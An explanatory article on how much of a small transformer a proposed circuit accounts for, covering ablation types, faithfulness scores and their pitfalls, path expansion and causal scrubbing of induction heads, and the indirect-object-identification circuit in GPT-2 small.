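# How much of a small model one circuit accounts for: ablation, path separation and the unexplained remainder

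## What a circuit is and what its share of a model can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network act on a given input and what each contributes to the output. Researchers often pick one narrow behaviour that a model performs reliably, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and look for the parts responsible. The set of parts they propose as the mechanism is called a circuit. Published circuits usually come with percentages. For example, a circuit might contain 1% of a model's connections and reproduce 90% of a behaviour. Neither number is the fraction of the model that somebody now understands, although both are easy to misread that way.

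### The model as a graph

Most of the circuits discussed here come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time using many simple units called neurons.

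*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that makes it natural to talk about separate parts. At every position the model keeps a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each head and each MLP block reads from the stream and adds its result back in, with the heads in a layer working in parallel. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. A researcher can therefore replace one term of the sum, leave the others unchanged, and see how this affects the later layers.

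Any component can take input from any earlier component, so the model is also a graph. Its nodes are components, and its edges connect one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the language model that circuit researchers have studied most. It has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts 32,491 edges. There are so many mainly because each head has three separate inputs, and each input has its own edges from everything earlier. Two of the inputs determine where the head attends, and the third determines what it copies. The total is exactly 32,491 if the token vectors count as a source and the final logits as a destination.

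A circuit is a subgraph of the model, made up of some of its nodes and edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses this definition, with nodes that can be as coarse as a whole MLP block or as fine as a neuron. The remainder is everything in the model outside the circuit.

### Switching parts off

The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. That value is commonly a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a stated dataset (mean ablation), or its output on a different input (resample ablation).

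Zero ablation and mean ablation delete different information. For example, the model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If every sentence in the dataset is like this one, a component's average output can still carry the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation then removes only the information about which name it is, while zero ablation removes both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make the general point in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant. The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task, and the same circuit can get very different scores under different ablations.

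Resample ablation is one use of a broader technique, activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and store the output of one component, such as an MLP block. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace that component's output with the stored one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching finds the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. It misses those that deal only with what the prompts share, such as being in English or asking for a location, because their outputs are much the same in both runs. Patching can also act on a single edge, by changing what one component sends to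 one receiver only.

Two experiments test a whole circuit. A sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives, while a necessity test ablates the circuit itself and measures how much is lost. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a simple example of both. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a small language model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". The sufficiency test zeroes every neuron outside the proposed circuit and measures that probability again. The necessity test restores those neurons and zeroes the ones in the circuit instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the sufficiency test and 0 on the necessity test. For 15 other examples, 14 circuits scored at least 0.95 on the sufficiency test with no more than 50 neurons, and the median size was 12.

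Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" in a weaker sense, for an activation that restores the behaviour when copied from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt. In their made-up example, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its stored value already reflects the head's output. Ablating everything except that neuron on a normal run would remove the behaviour, so the neuron alone would fail the sufficiency test defined above, which requires the whole chain.

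### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually report the result of a sufficiency test as faithfulness. The version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, and that Mueller and colleagues adopted for their benchmark, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures how well the model does the task. It is usually the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Its value is m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) with every component ablated, and m(C) with every component outside the circuit ablated.

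Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. The gap between ablated and intact is 3.5 and the circuit recovers 2.8 of it, so its faithfulness is 0.8. Subtracting the ablated model's score removes the 0.5 in favour of the right answer that is there without any circuit. Some work skips this subtraction. For example, Miller and colleagues use a score that divides the circuit's logit difference directly by the model's, which here would give 0.825 for the circuit and 0.125 for an empty one.

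The score can rise above 1 or fall below 0, although it looks like a percentage. If the circuit alone scored 4.7, its faithfulness would be 1.2. This happens when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer in the intact model, because ablating everything outside the circuit removes their effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, since a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look complete. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt, and reports that a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin, while a larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model.

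In the other direction, a circuit that scored −0.2 alone would also have a faithfulness of −0.2, because (−0.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = −0.2. Negative faithfulness means that the remaining parts, cut off from the parts they normally work with, push the output further from the right answer than no circuit at all would. This isn't rare for circuits found by automatic search. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found with a fast approximation to patching each edge, scored −0.12 on one word order of the name-prediction task and −0.85 on prompts with three people. In both cases the test used the same type of prompt as the search.

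Faithfulness can exceed 1, and Mueller and colleagues use two scores that treat this differently. Each combines faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The first rewards higher faithfulness without limit, which suits a search for the parts that help. The second measures the distance from 1, which suits an account of what the model does. The second is the relevant score for how much of the model a circuit accounts for, and it treats a circuit at 1.2 as being as far off as a circuit at 0.8.

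*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a circuit could match the full model on any single input while computing a very different function, so even a score of exactly 1 on one input doesn't show that the two compute the same thing. The score also covers only what the experiment ablated. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the replacement happens only at the position where the model gives its answer, and all the earlier positions run as normal. The 60% is therefore the share of the margin when everything upstream of that position is intact.

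The faithfulness scores of a circuit and the remainder need not add up to 1, so a faithfulness of 0.8 does not mean that the remainder does the other 0.2. The logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain patching results also illustrate this. If a behaviour needs parts A and B together (an AND gate), keeping either part alone gives 0, so the two scores add up to 0. If either part is enough by itself (an OR gate), keeping either one alone gives 1, so the scores add up to 2.

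### Four quantities called a share

Someone who says that a circuit is some percentage of a model may mean any of four things. It helps to have one invented case with a value for each.

A hypothetical model has 1,000 edges, each able to carry eight independent numbers. Ten of these edges form its circuit for choosing between "is" and "are". On that task the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.65. Each of the ten edges uses one of its eight numbers to carry "singular or plural" and the other seven for other tasks, such as closing quotation marks or tracking a list. The model's loss, its average penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next, is 3.0 over ordinary text. It rises to 3.3 without the ten edges and to 9.0 with everything ablated.

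| Share of what | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour, on one task | (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) | 90% |
| The parts, here edges | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| The drop in loss over all the data | (3.3 − 3.0) / (9.0 − 3.0) | 5% |
| The representational capacity | (10 × 1) / (1,000 × 8) | 0.125% |

The ten edges are 1% of the edges, but the task uses only an eighth of what they carry. The task's share of capacity could also be higher than 1%. If the task filled all eight numbers on its ten edges, and the other 990 edges had room for only one number each, it would use 80 of 1,070, or about 7.5%. The share of capacity can't be worked out from the edge count alone.

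The loss figure is higher than the edge figure for a related reason, which is that removing the edges also damages the model's handling of quotation marks and lists. For a different circuit, the loss figure could be near zero. If a circuit only completes one rare phrase, it might be the whole mechanism for that behaviour, but removing it would hardly change the loss because the phrase hardly ever occurs. Faithfulness cannot replace this measurement because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result supports claims only about the prompts in the experiment.

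The share of parts depends on the choice of unit. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325. A circuit that connects each of the 156 components to the token vectors by one edge and to the output by another has only 312 edges, yet it contains every head and every MLP block. Counting whole heads overstates the share instead, because including a head brings in all of its outgoing edges whether the task uses them or not. The share also depends on how faithful the circuit is required to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares a standard version of GPT-2 small with an adversarially trained one. In the standard version, the faithfulness curve flattens after 85 to 90%, and closing the rest of the gap takes a much larger circuit. Neither a circuit's size nor its faithfulness score is very informative without the other.

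Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define capacity as the fraction of a dimension that a layer gives to each feature of the input. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Three features can share two dimensions, with two-thirds of a dimension each, but this causes some interference between them. This is superposition, the storage of more features or computations than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect a lot of it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, and all their output has to pass through that stream.

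Experiments also show that one part can serve several tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for predicting a name and one for giving the colour of one object in a list of coloured objects. Of the 32 heads they counted, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. So the shares of different circuits can't simply be added. If five tasks all use the same 1% of the edges, together they still use only 1%. A hundred small circuits might therefore cover most of a model or very little of it.

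### What the remainder may contain

The remainder is everything outside the circuit, and a low or a high faithfulness score says little about what is in it.

Some of the unexplained remainder is noise, meaning activity that reaches the output without helping on the task. Merullo and colleagues studied three heads that name prediction relies on to steer the model away from the repeated name. These heads are also active on the coloured-objects task, where they spread their signal over all the candidate colours and the answer to the example question. Replacing their output there improved the logit difference by roughly 1 to 3%. Whether a component counts as noise therefore depends on the task.

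In any model that does many things, the largest portion probably consists of parts that serve other tasks. Some of these also contribute to the behaviour in the background, such as the parts that detect that the next word should be a name. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on how one defines the task, which the ablation partly determines.

A backup head takes over a job when the head that normally does it is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower the total by only 0.3, so a necessity test would measure less than a third of the head's normal contribution. A sufficiency test doesn't reveal the backup at all, because it ablates the backup along with everything else outside the circuit.

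Unlike a backup, a second mechanism is already active in the intact model. Marks and colleagues describe two pathways that Pythia-70M, a small open language model, uses to choose the verb after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like". One detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs in general. The other starts the same way but uses features that detect the start of the relative clause to carry that information to the clause's end. Their circuit includes both pathways, but if it had included only the first, the second would have been part of the unexplained remainder even though it helps with the same task.

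Sufficiency alone cannot rule this out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states formally that showing one set of components can change a behaviour does not establish that the behaviour depends on that set, or that no other set would do as well. Completeness is the claim that the remainder contains nothing that serves the behaviour, and researchers test it in two ways. One, which Marks and colleagues use, is to compute the faithfulness formula for the remainder alone and look for a score near 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta. About 200 MLP neurons score close to 1 on their own, while the rest score close to 0. Minimality is the separate claim that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. Heimersheim and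 Nanda note that researchers typically do not make this claim, so a published circuit may well include parts that the behaviour does not need.

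## Induction heads in a two-layer transformer: separating paths and resampling the rest

A circuit's unexplained remainder is easiest to examine in a model small enough to write out in full. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. In the two-layer models, they found a circuit that continues repeated text, built around what they called induction heads. The circuit became well known, partly because a few sentences seemed to explain it. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tested this short explanation more strictly and found that it recovered only 35% of what the induction heads contribute.

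### How the circuit works

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and the head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream.

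Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text later reaches "Durs" again. The next token should probably be "ley". The circuit produces it in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before. At the first "ley" it writes a record that the preceding token was "urs".
2. An induction head in the second layer builds its keys from these records. At the second "urs", its query matches the key that records "urs", so it attends to the first "ley".
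3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "ley".

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between these two heads K-composition, because the output of the first head shapes the keys of the second. In Q-composition it shapes the queries, and in V-composition it shapes the values. K- and Q-composition change where the second head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves from there.

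The researchers tested their account by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the account. The matrix that matches queries to keys through the previous-token head and the matrix that turns an attended token into logits both mostly favour identical tokens.

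The original diagram of composition between heads showed one first-layer head feeding the induction heads and almost no other composition, but a software bug had made it inaccurate. The corrected diagram still shows the strong link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Every path from token to output

The logits of an attention-only model are a sum over paths. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns vectors into logits. Let H₁ stand for everything the first-layer heads do to the residual stream, and H₂ for everything the second-layer heads do. Each layer adds its output to what it read, so for input tokens x

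logits = W_U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) W_E x

and multiplying out the brackets gives

logits = W_U W_E x + W_U (H₁ + H₂) W_E x + W_U H₂ H₁ W_E x

The first term is the direct path, which goes from the token to the output without passing through any head. It depends only on the current token, so at most it can capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The middle term contains the paths through one head. The last term contains the paths through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair of heads a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern and moves its own information. A model with eight heads per layer has 1 direct path, 16 one-head paths and 64 two-head paths.

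The split is exact when the attention patterns are held fixed and layer normalisation is left out. The patterns must be fixed because a head is a linear map only for a given pattern. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors each layer reads, and Elhage and colleagues omit it for simplicity.

In one sense this accounts for the whole model, since the terms add up exactly to the logits. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of how each attended token affects each possible output has 2.5 billion entries for a single head. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can hold all of it in their head.

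### Adding the paths back in order

To find out which terms matter, they measured the loss with only the short paths present and then added the longer ones. Running each path separately would be very slow, so they used a procedure that needs only a few runs of the ordinary model:

1. Run the model on a text and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss.
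3. Run it again with the saved patterns, this time adding the head outputs saved in step 2. The heads computed those outputs from the token vectors alone, so the logits now contain the direct path and every one-head path. Record the loss and save the new head outputs.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model this adds the two-head paths and restores the intact model.

A made-up example with single numbers in place of vectors shows why this works. The token's value is 1, the only first-layer head multiplies its input by 2, and the only second-layer head multiplies its input by 3. In the intact model, the stream holds 1 + 2 = 3 after the first layer and 3 + 9 = 12 after the second. Step 2 outputs 1 and saves the head outputs 2 and 3. Step 3 outputs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and saves 2 and 9. Step 4 outputs 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The direct path therefore contributes 1, the one-head paths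 5 and the two-head path 6.

With a real model, the researchers take differences between losses. Loss isn't linear in the logits, so the credit they give a group of paths depends on when they add it. They add the two-head paths last and credit them only with improvements that the shorter paths have not already made.

In the two-layer model, the two-head paths lowered the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues concluded that analysis should focus on the direct path and the one-head paths, and that the most important one-head paths go through the second layer, which contains the induction heads.

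The small last term rules out a large role for V-composition, but it does not show that the heads hardly work together. The saved attention patterns come from the intact model, where the induction heads' attention already depends on the previous-token head. That head's most important contribution is therefore present in the patterns from step 2 onwards, and the procedure attributes it to the one-head paths through the induction heads, even though the mechanism needs two heads. Elhage and colleagues stress this limit and note that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition.

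The method also requires a model without MLP blocks, because their neurons are nonlinear and can't be multiplied out in this way. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads built on the same K-composition in large models, but there they could expand only the paths that avoid the MLP blocks.

### Causal scrubbing

Knowing that a path matters doesn't establish what information it carries. An explanation of the induction circuit makes claims about this information, for example that the keys carry the identity of the previous token and nothing else important. Causal scrubbing tests such claims with ablations. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as an algorithm for evaluating hypotheses about what information is present at each part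 of a model and how the model combines it.

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the model's computation, from the input to the loss. Researchers may rewrite this graph, for instance by splitting a layer into its heads, as long as it gives the same result on every input in the dataset. The second is a smaller graph of the proposed explanation, whose nodes compute things a person can follow. The third is a mapping from each node and edge of the explanation to a node and edge of the model. Under the hypothesis, any model node with no counterpart in the explanation is unimportant for the behaviour.

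Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is above 3, node B represents whether the second is, node D represents whether either of these is true, and node C is unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, A's output on the input (8, 0, 4) should do just as well as its output on (5, 6, 7), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's output can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that A receives, since only the first should affect A.

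The algorithm makes all these replacements at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each node that feeds the output and has a counterpart in the explanation, draw a random input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference input. Compute the node's activation by repeating this step for everything that feeds it, with the new input as the reference.
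3. For nodes without a counterpart, use their activations on a random input. Unimportant nodes that feed the same node share one random input.
4. Compute the loss, and average it over many reference inputs.

A plain sufficiency test with resample ablation replaces only the activations outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside it, so a hypothesis that includes the right heads can still score lower if it wrongly describes what they do.

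Redwood Research preferred resampling to zero and mean ablation because it wanted to test whether a component carries relevant information about the current input. Even if the component carries none, the rest of the model may still depend on its output having the usual size and spread. An activation from another input keeps that size and spread, whereas a vector of zeros or an average can put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

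The team reports results as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_base − L_scrubbed) / (L_base − L_model)

This measure has the same form as faithfulness, with loss in place of a task score, so it can also exceed 100% or be negative. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements, and L_base is the loss of a chosen baseline. The hypothesis that everything matters permits no replacements and scores 100%, so a high score is informative only if the hypothesis also permits many replacements.

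### Refining the induction hypothesis

For the induction experiments, the team used another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. It identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. The dataset was web text cut off after tokens for which repeating what followed an earlier occurrence tends to predict the next token better than simple word-pair statistics do. The team chose texts by their last token alone, without checking whether repetition was correct in each case, so an explanation also had to cover texts on which induction gives the wrong answer.

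The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on this dataset. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text and everything else ran normally, the loss rose to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap. They measure how well a hypothesis explains the contribution of the two heads on selected tokens, with the direct path and the other second-layer heads intact. The hypotheses recovered less when the team measured on all tokens.

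In the simple account, an induction head's values and queries come from the token embeddings alone, and its keys come from the previous-token head, which attends to exactly the previous position. The team tested the claims about values, queries and keys separately and then together, and did the same for five refinements.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
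| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads left fully intact, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified for queries; keys as two rows up | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
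| Also a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, for keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. These heads change the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have presumably adapted to the change. Taking the first-layer heads' attention patterns from an unrelated text keeps the heads' average effect and removes anything that depends on the actual context. This refinement raised the score from 35% to 62%.

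The next hypothesis lets the heads match more than one token. In the "Dursley" example, "D" and "urs" both occurred before, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. The score rose to 76% when queries and keys could use the current token and the two before it.

Three first-layer heads unexpectedly accounted for most of the rest. They attend to copies of the current token wherever these occur in the text. In this model, the values that first-layer heads read contain no position information, so attending to a distant copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. Resampling the attention pattern from another text disrupts this, because the copies there are in different places. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact brought the score to 91%.

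The team found that hypothesis too permissive because it specified almost nothing about what the four heads do. They rewrote the output of each of the three copy-attending heads as an error term plus what the output would be if the head attended only to the current token, then resampled the error term. They used the rewritten heads for the queries and returned to the stricter treatment of the keys. The new hypothesis scored 86%. It is a better explanation than the 91% version in one important respect, because it specifies what the three heads contribute.

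The last three points came from accounting for irregularities in the previous-token head, which behaves differently around curly quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop. The team used a rule based on these irregularities to group positions, swapped the head's attention only between positions in the same group, and reached 89%. They described the rule as clearly incomplete.

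In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the separate ones. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured score is 0.35. For the final version, 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.97 is 0.88, and the measured score is 0.89. We would expect roughly this if an induction head needs all three inputs to be right and their errors are independent. Three claims that each look mostly correct can therefore together give an explanation that misses most of the effect.

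With a score of 35%, the simple version of the original account fails as a complete description of these heads. The score doesn't overturn the observation that they attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and Elhage and colleagues had already written that induction heads can be more complicated than the minimal circuit. The team asked some of the researchers behind the work on induction heads to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

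### Parentheses, and a score of 87% for a constant guess

The second test case was a classifier that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. "(())" is balanced, while "())(" and ")(" are not. The model has three layers with two heads each, and every position can attend to every other. Its loss on randomly generated strings was 0.0003.

The high-level hypothesis was that only three heads send important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and that it starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. More detailed versions of the hypothesis add how the heads get this information, with a first-layer head computing the proportion of opening parentheses and the depth-checking head combining separate evidence from every position.

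The baseline here was 4.30, the model's loss with the true labels randomly shuffled. Each scrubbed loss below is calculated from its percentage and this baseline, except the 1.22, which the team reported.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads, with two checking only for equal numbers | 88% | about 0.52 |
| The same, with those two also checking the first parenthesis | 93% | about 0.30 |
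| Also where those two heads get their information | 88% | about 0.52 |
| Instead, where the depth-checking head gets its information | 77% | about 0.99 |
| The same, with a more accurate account of the proportions | 84% | about 0.69 |
| Both sets of details together | 72% | 1.22 |

These scores look respectable until one compares them with a program that ignores the string. In the dataset, 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that always gives a probability of 0.26 to "balanced" has an average loss of

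−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.350 + 0.223 = 0.573

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. On the loss-recovered scale this is 1 − 0.573 / 4.30, or about 87%. The hypotheses that scored 88% and 93% therefore do better than the constant guess, and those that scored 84%, 77% and 72% do worse. If the constant guess were the baseline, the 93% would become about 47%, and the 72% about −113%.

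The constant guess scores so well because the baseline is poor. The intact model puts almost all its probability on one answer every time. When the labels are shuffled, about 39% of those answers are wrong, and logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A scrubbed model has a milder form of the same problem.

After publication, the team acknowledged that the table should have included the constant guess, but maintained that the 72% hypothesis was still informative. They expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to make it less confident would easily beat a constant. One of their results supports this. A version of the hypothesis with a loss of 0.56, almost the same as the constant guess, classified 87% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" is right on 74%, so the scrubbed model kept some information about the strings. A critic replied that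 nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant without a very thorough justification, which seems fair for a number presented as the share of performance explained.

A high score for a hypothesis is also weak evidence for any single claim within it. The hypothesis that includes the source of the equal-number check scored 88%. When the team took the first-layer head that is supposed to supply that information and replaced its output with its output on a random string, the score fell only to 84%, so the claim about that head accounted for just four points.

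### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

As Redwood Research notes, the test hardly penalises a hypothesis based on the wrong feature if that feature usually occurs with the right one. In the first row of the parenthesis table, the hypothesis that two heads check only for equal numbers scored 88%. Without the better version for comparison, that score would not have shown that the hypothesis was incomplete. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't distinguish them at all.

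An incomplete hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, as a circuit with a faithfulness above 1 does. In a model that relies on a rule of thumb, these may be the parts that suppress the rule on inputs where it fails.

Independent resampling can also inflate a score. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and should normally score lower. In the parenthesis model, however, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the team split the depth-checking head's input into separate terms and drew each from a different string. Several terms had occasionally carried false evidence of imbalance at once, and mixing terms from different strings diluted it. The team did not accept the gain as genuine.

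As a remedy, they propose letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. For instance, the adversary could require the split terms to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also allows, and this would bring the score back to 77%. Their broader argument is that an explanation of a network is more like a case built on evidence, which later evidence can overturn, than like a proof.

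Causal scrubbing can't test some hypotheses. It swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a feature, which is awkward for continuous quantities such as a proportion. Matching inputs may also not exist, since a long text may be the only one in the dataset with a given name at given positions. Redwood worked on a version with approximate swaps but had not settled how to define it. The algorithm can also require too much computation, because it follows every path through the explanation separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Testing the full parenthesis hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 strings in a single run.

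### What later work kept

One author wrote a few months after publication that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. He could no longer say whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. He suggested judging explanations by what they let people do, such as construct inputs on which the model fails, and using loss recovered only as a guide when searching for explanations.

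In a later review he still considered it the most reasonable metric for how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, but he said the project's main contribution was negative results, which had persuaded the team to abandon interpretability research. He thought few others had adopted the method because it is laborious to implement and makes explanations look bad, and because researchers in the field were not very interested in checking whether their explanations are faithful. Another researcher had worried from the start that the standard might be too strict for anything to count as a circuit.

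A colleague replied that causal scrubbing had seen more use than this suggests, mostly on very small models. He had used it to test an existing explanation of a network trained on modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up well. Resampling activations from other inputs also carried over into automatic circuit search. An ACDC author names causal scrubbing as an inspiration for that program, which searches a model's edges for a circuit, but says ACDC is for finding a hypothesis, while causal scrubbing is mostly for testing an existing one. The team also applied causal scrubbing to the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small, with results that the reviewing author called mediocre.

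## Name prediction in GPT-2 small: keeping only the circuit

Redwood Research also looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model predicts a name and reports that 26 attention heads achieve 87% of its performance. This is the most studied circuit in any language model. Later tests have given scores from 22% to about 150%, mostly because they differ in what they ablate and what they replace it with.

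### The task and the 26 heads

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

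Whether an answer counts as an error on this task depends on the scoring. The model looks less reliable when other words count as possible answers too. It gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Mueller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92% when the model generated the next word freely, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

One way to do the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit does roughly this with seven groups of heads, each acting at one position in the sentence.

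| Group | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Use that record to detect the repetition |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
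| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the logits. They patched one route at a time, such as the route from a head straight to the output, with activations from a sentence that had three different names. Three heads stood out for raising the logit difference. These heads gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average, and in a separate test they reproduced a name they attended to in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The team then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process back to the start of the circuit.

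The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. Changing only the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as changing the same information in the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads therefore work differently here than in the two-layer model, where they copied the next token.

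The circuit contains 18% of the model's 144 heads. It includes each of these heads at only one position, so Wang and colleagues also give its size as 1.1% of all head-position pairs, which implies sentences of about 16 tokens.

### How the 87% came about

For the sufficiency test, the team kept each of the 26 heads at its own position and mean-ablated every other head output. They took the averages from sentences with the same template but three different names, so that no name is repeated and none is the right answer. They had first averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, but ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads then made little difference. Since every IOI sentence repeats a name, the average output of these heads still contained information about the repetition.

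With only the circuit left, the logit difference was 0.46 below the intact model's 3.56. This is a 13% shortfall, so the circuit alone produces 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The calculation doesn't subtract the logit difference an empty circuit would produce.

The test ablated only attention heads. It left all the MLP blocks running, although they aren't part of the proposed circuit and the model can't do the task when every MLP block after the first layer is ablated.

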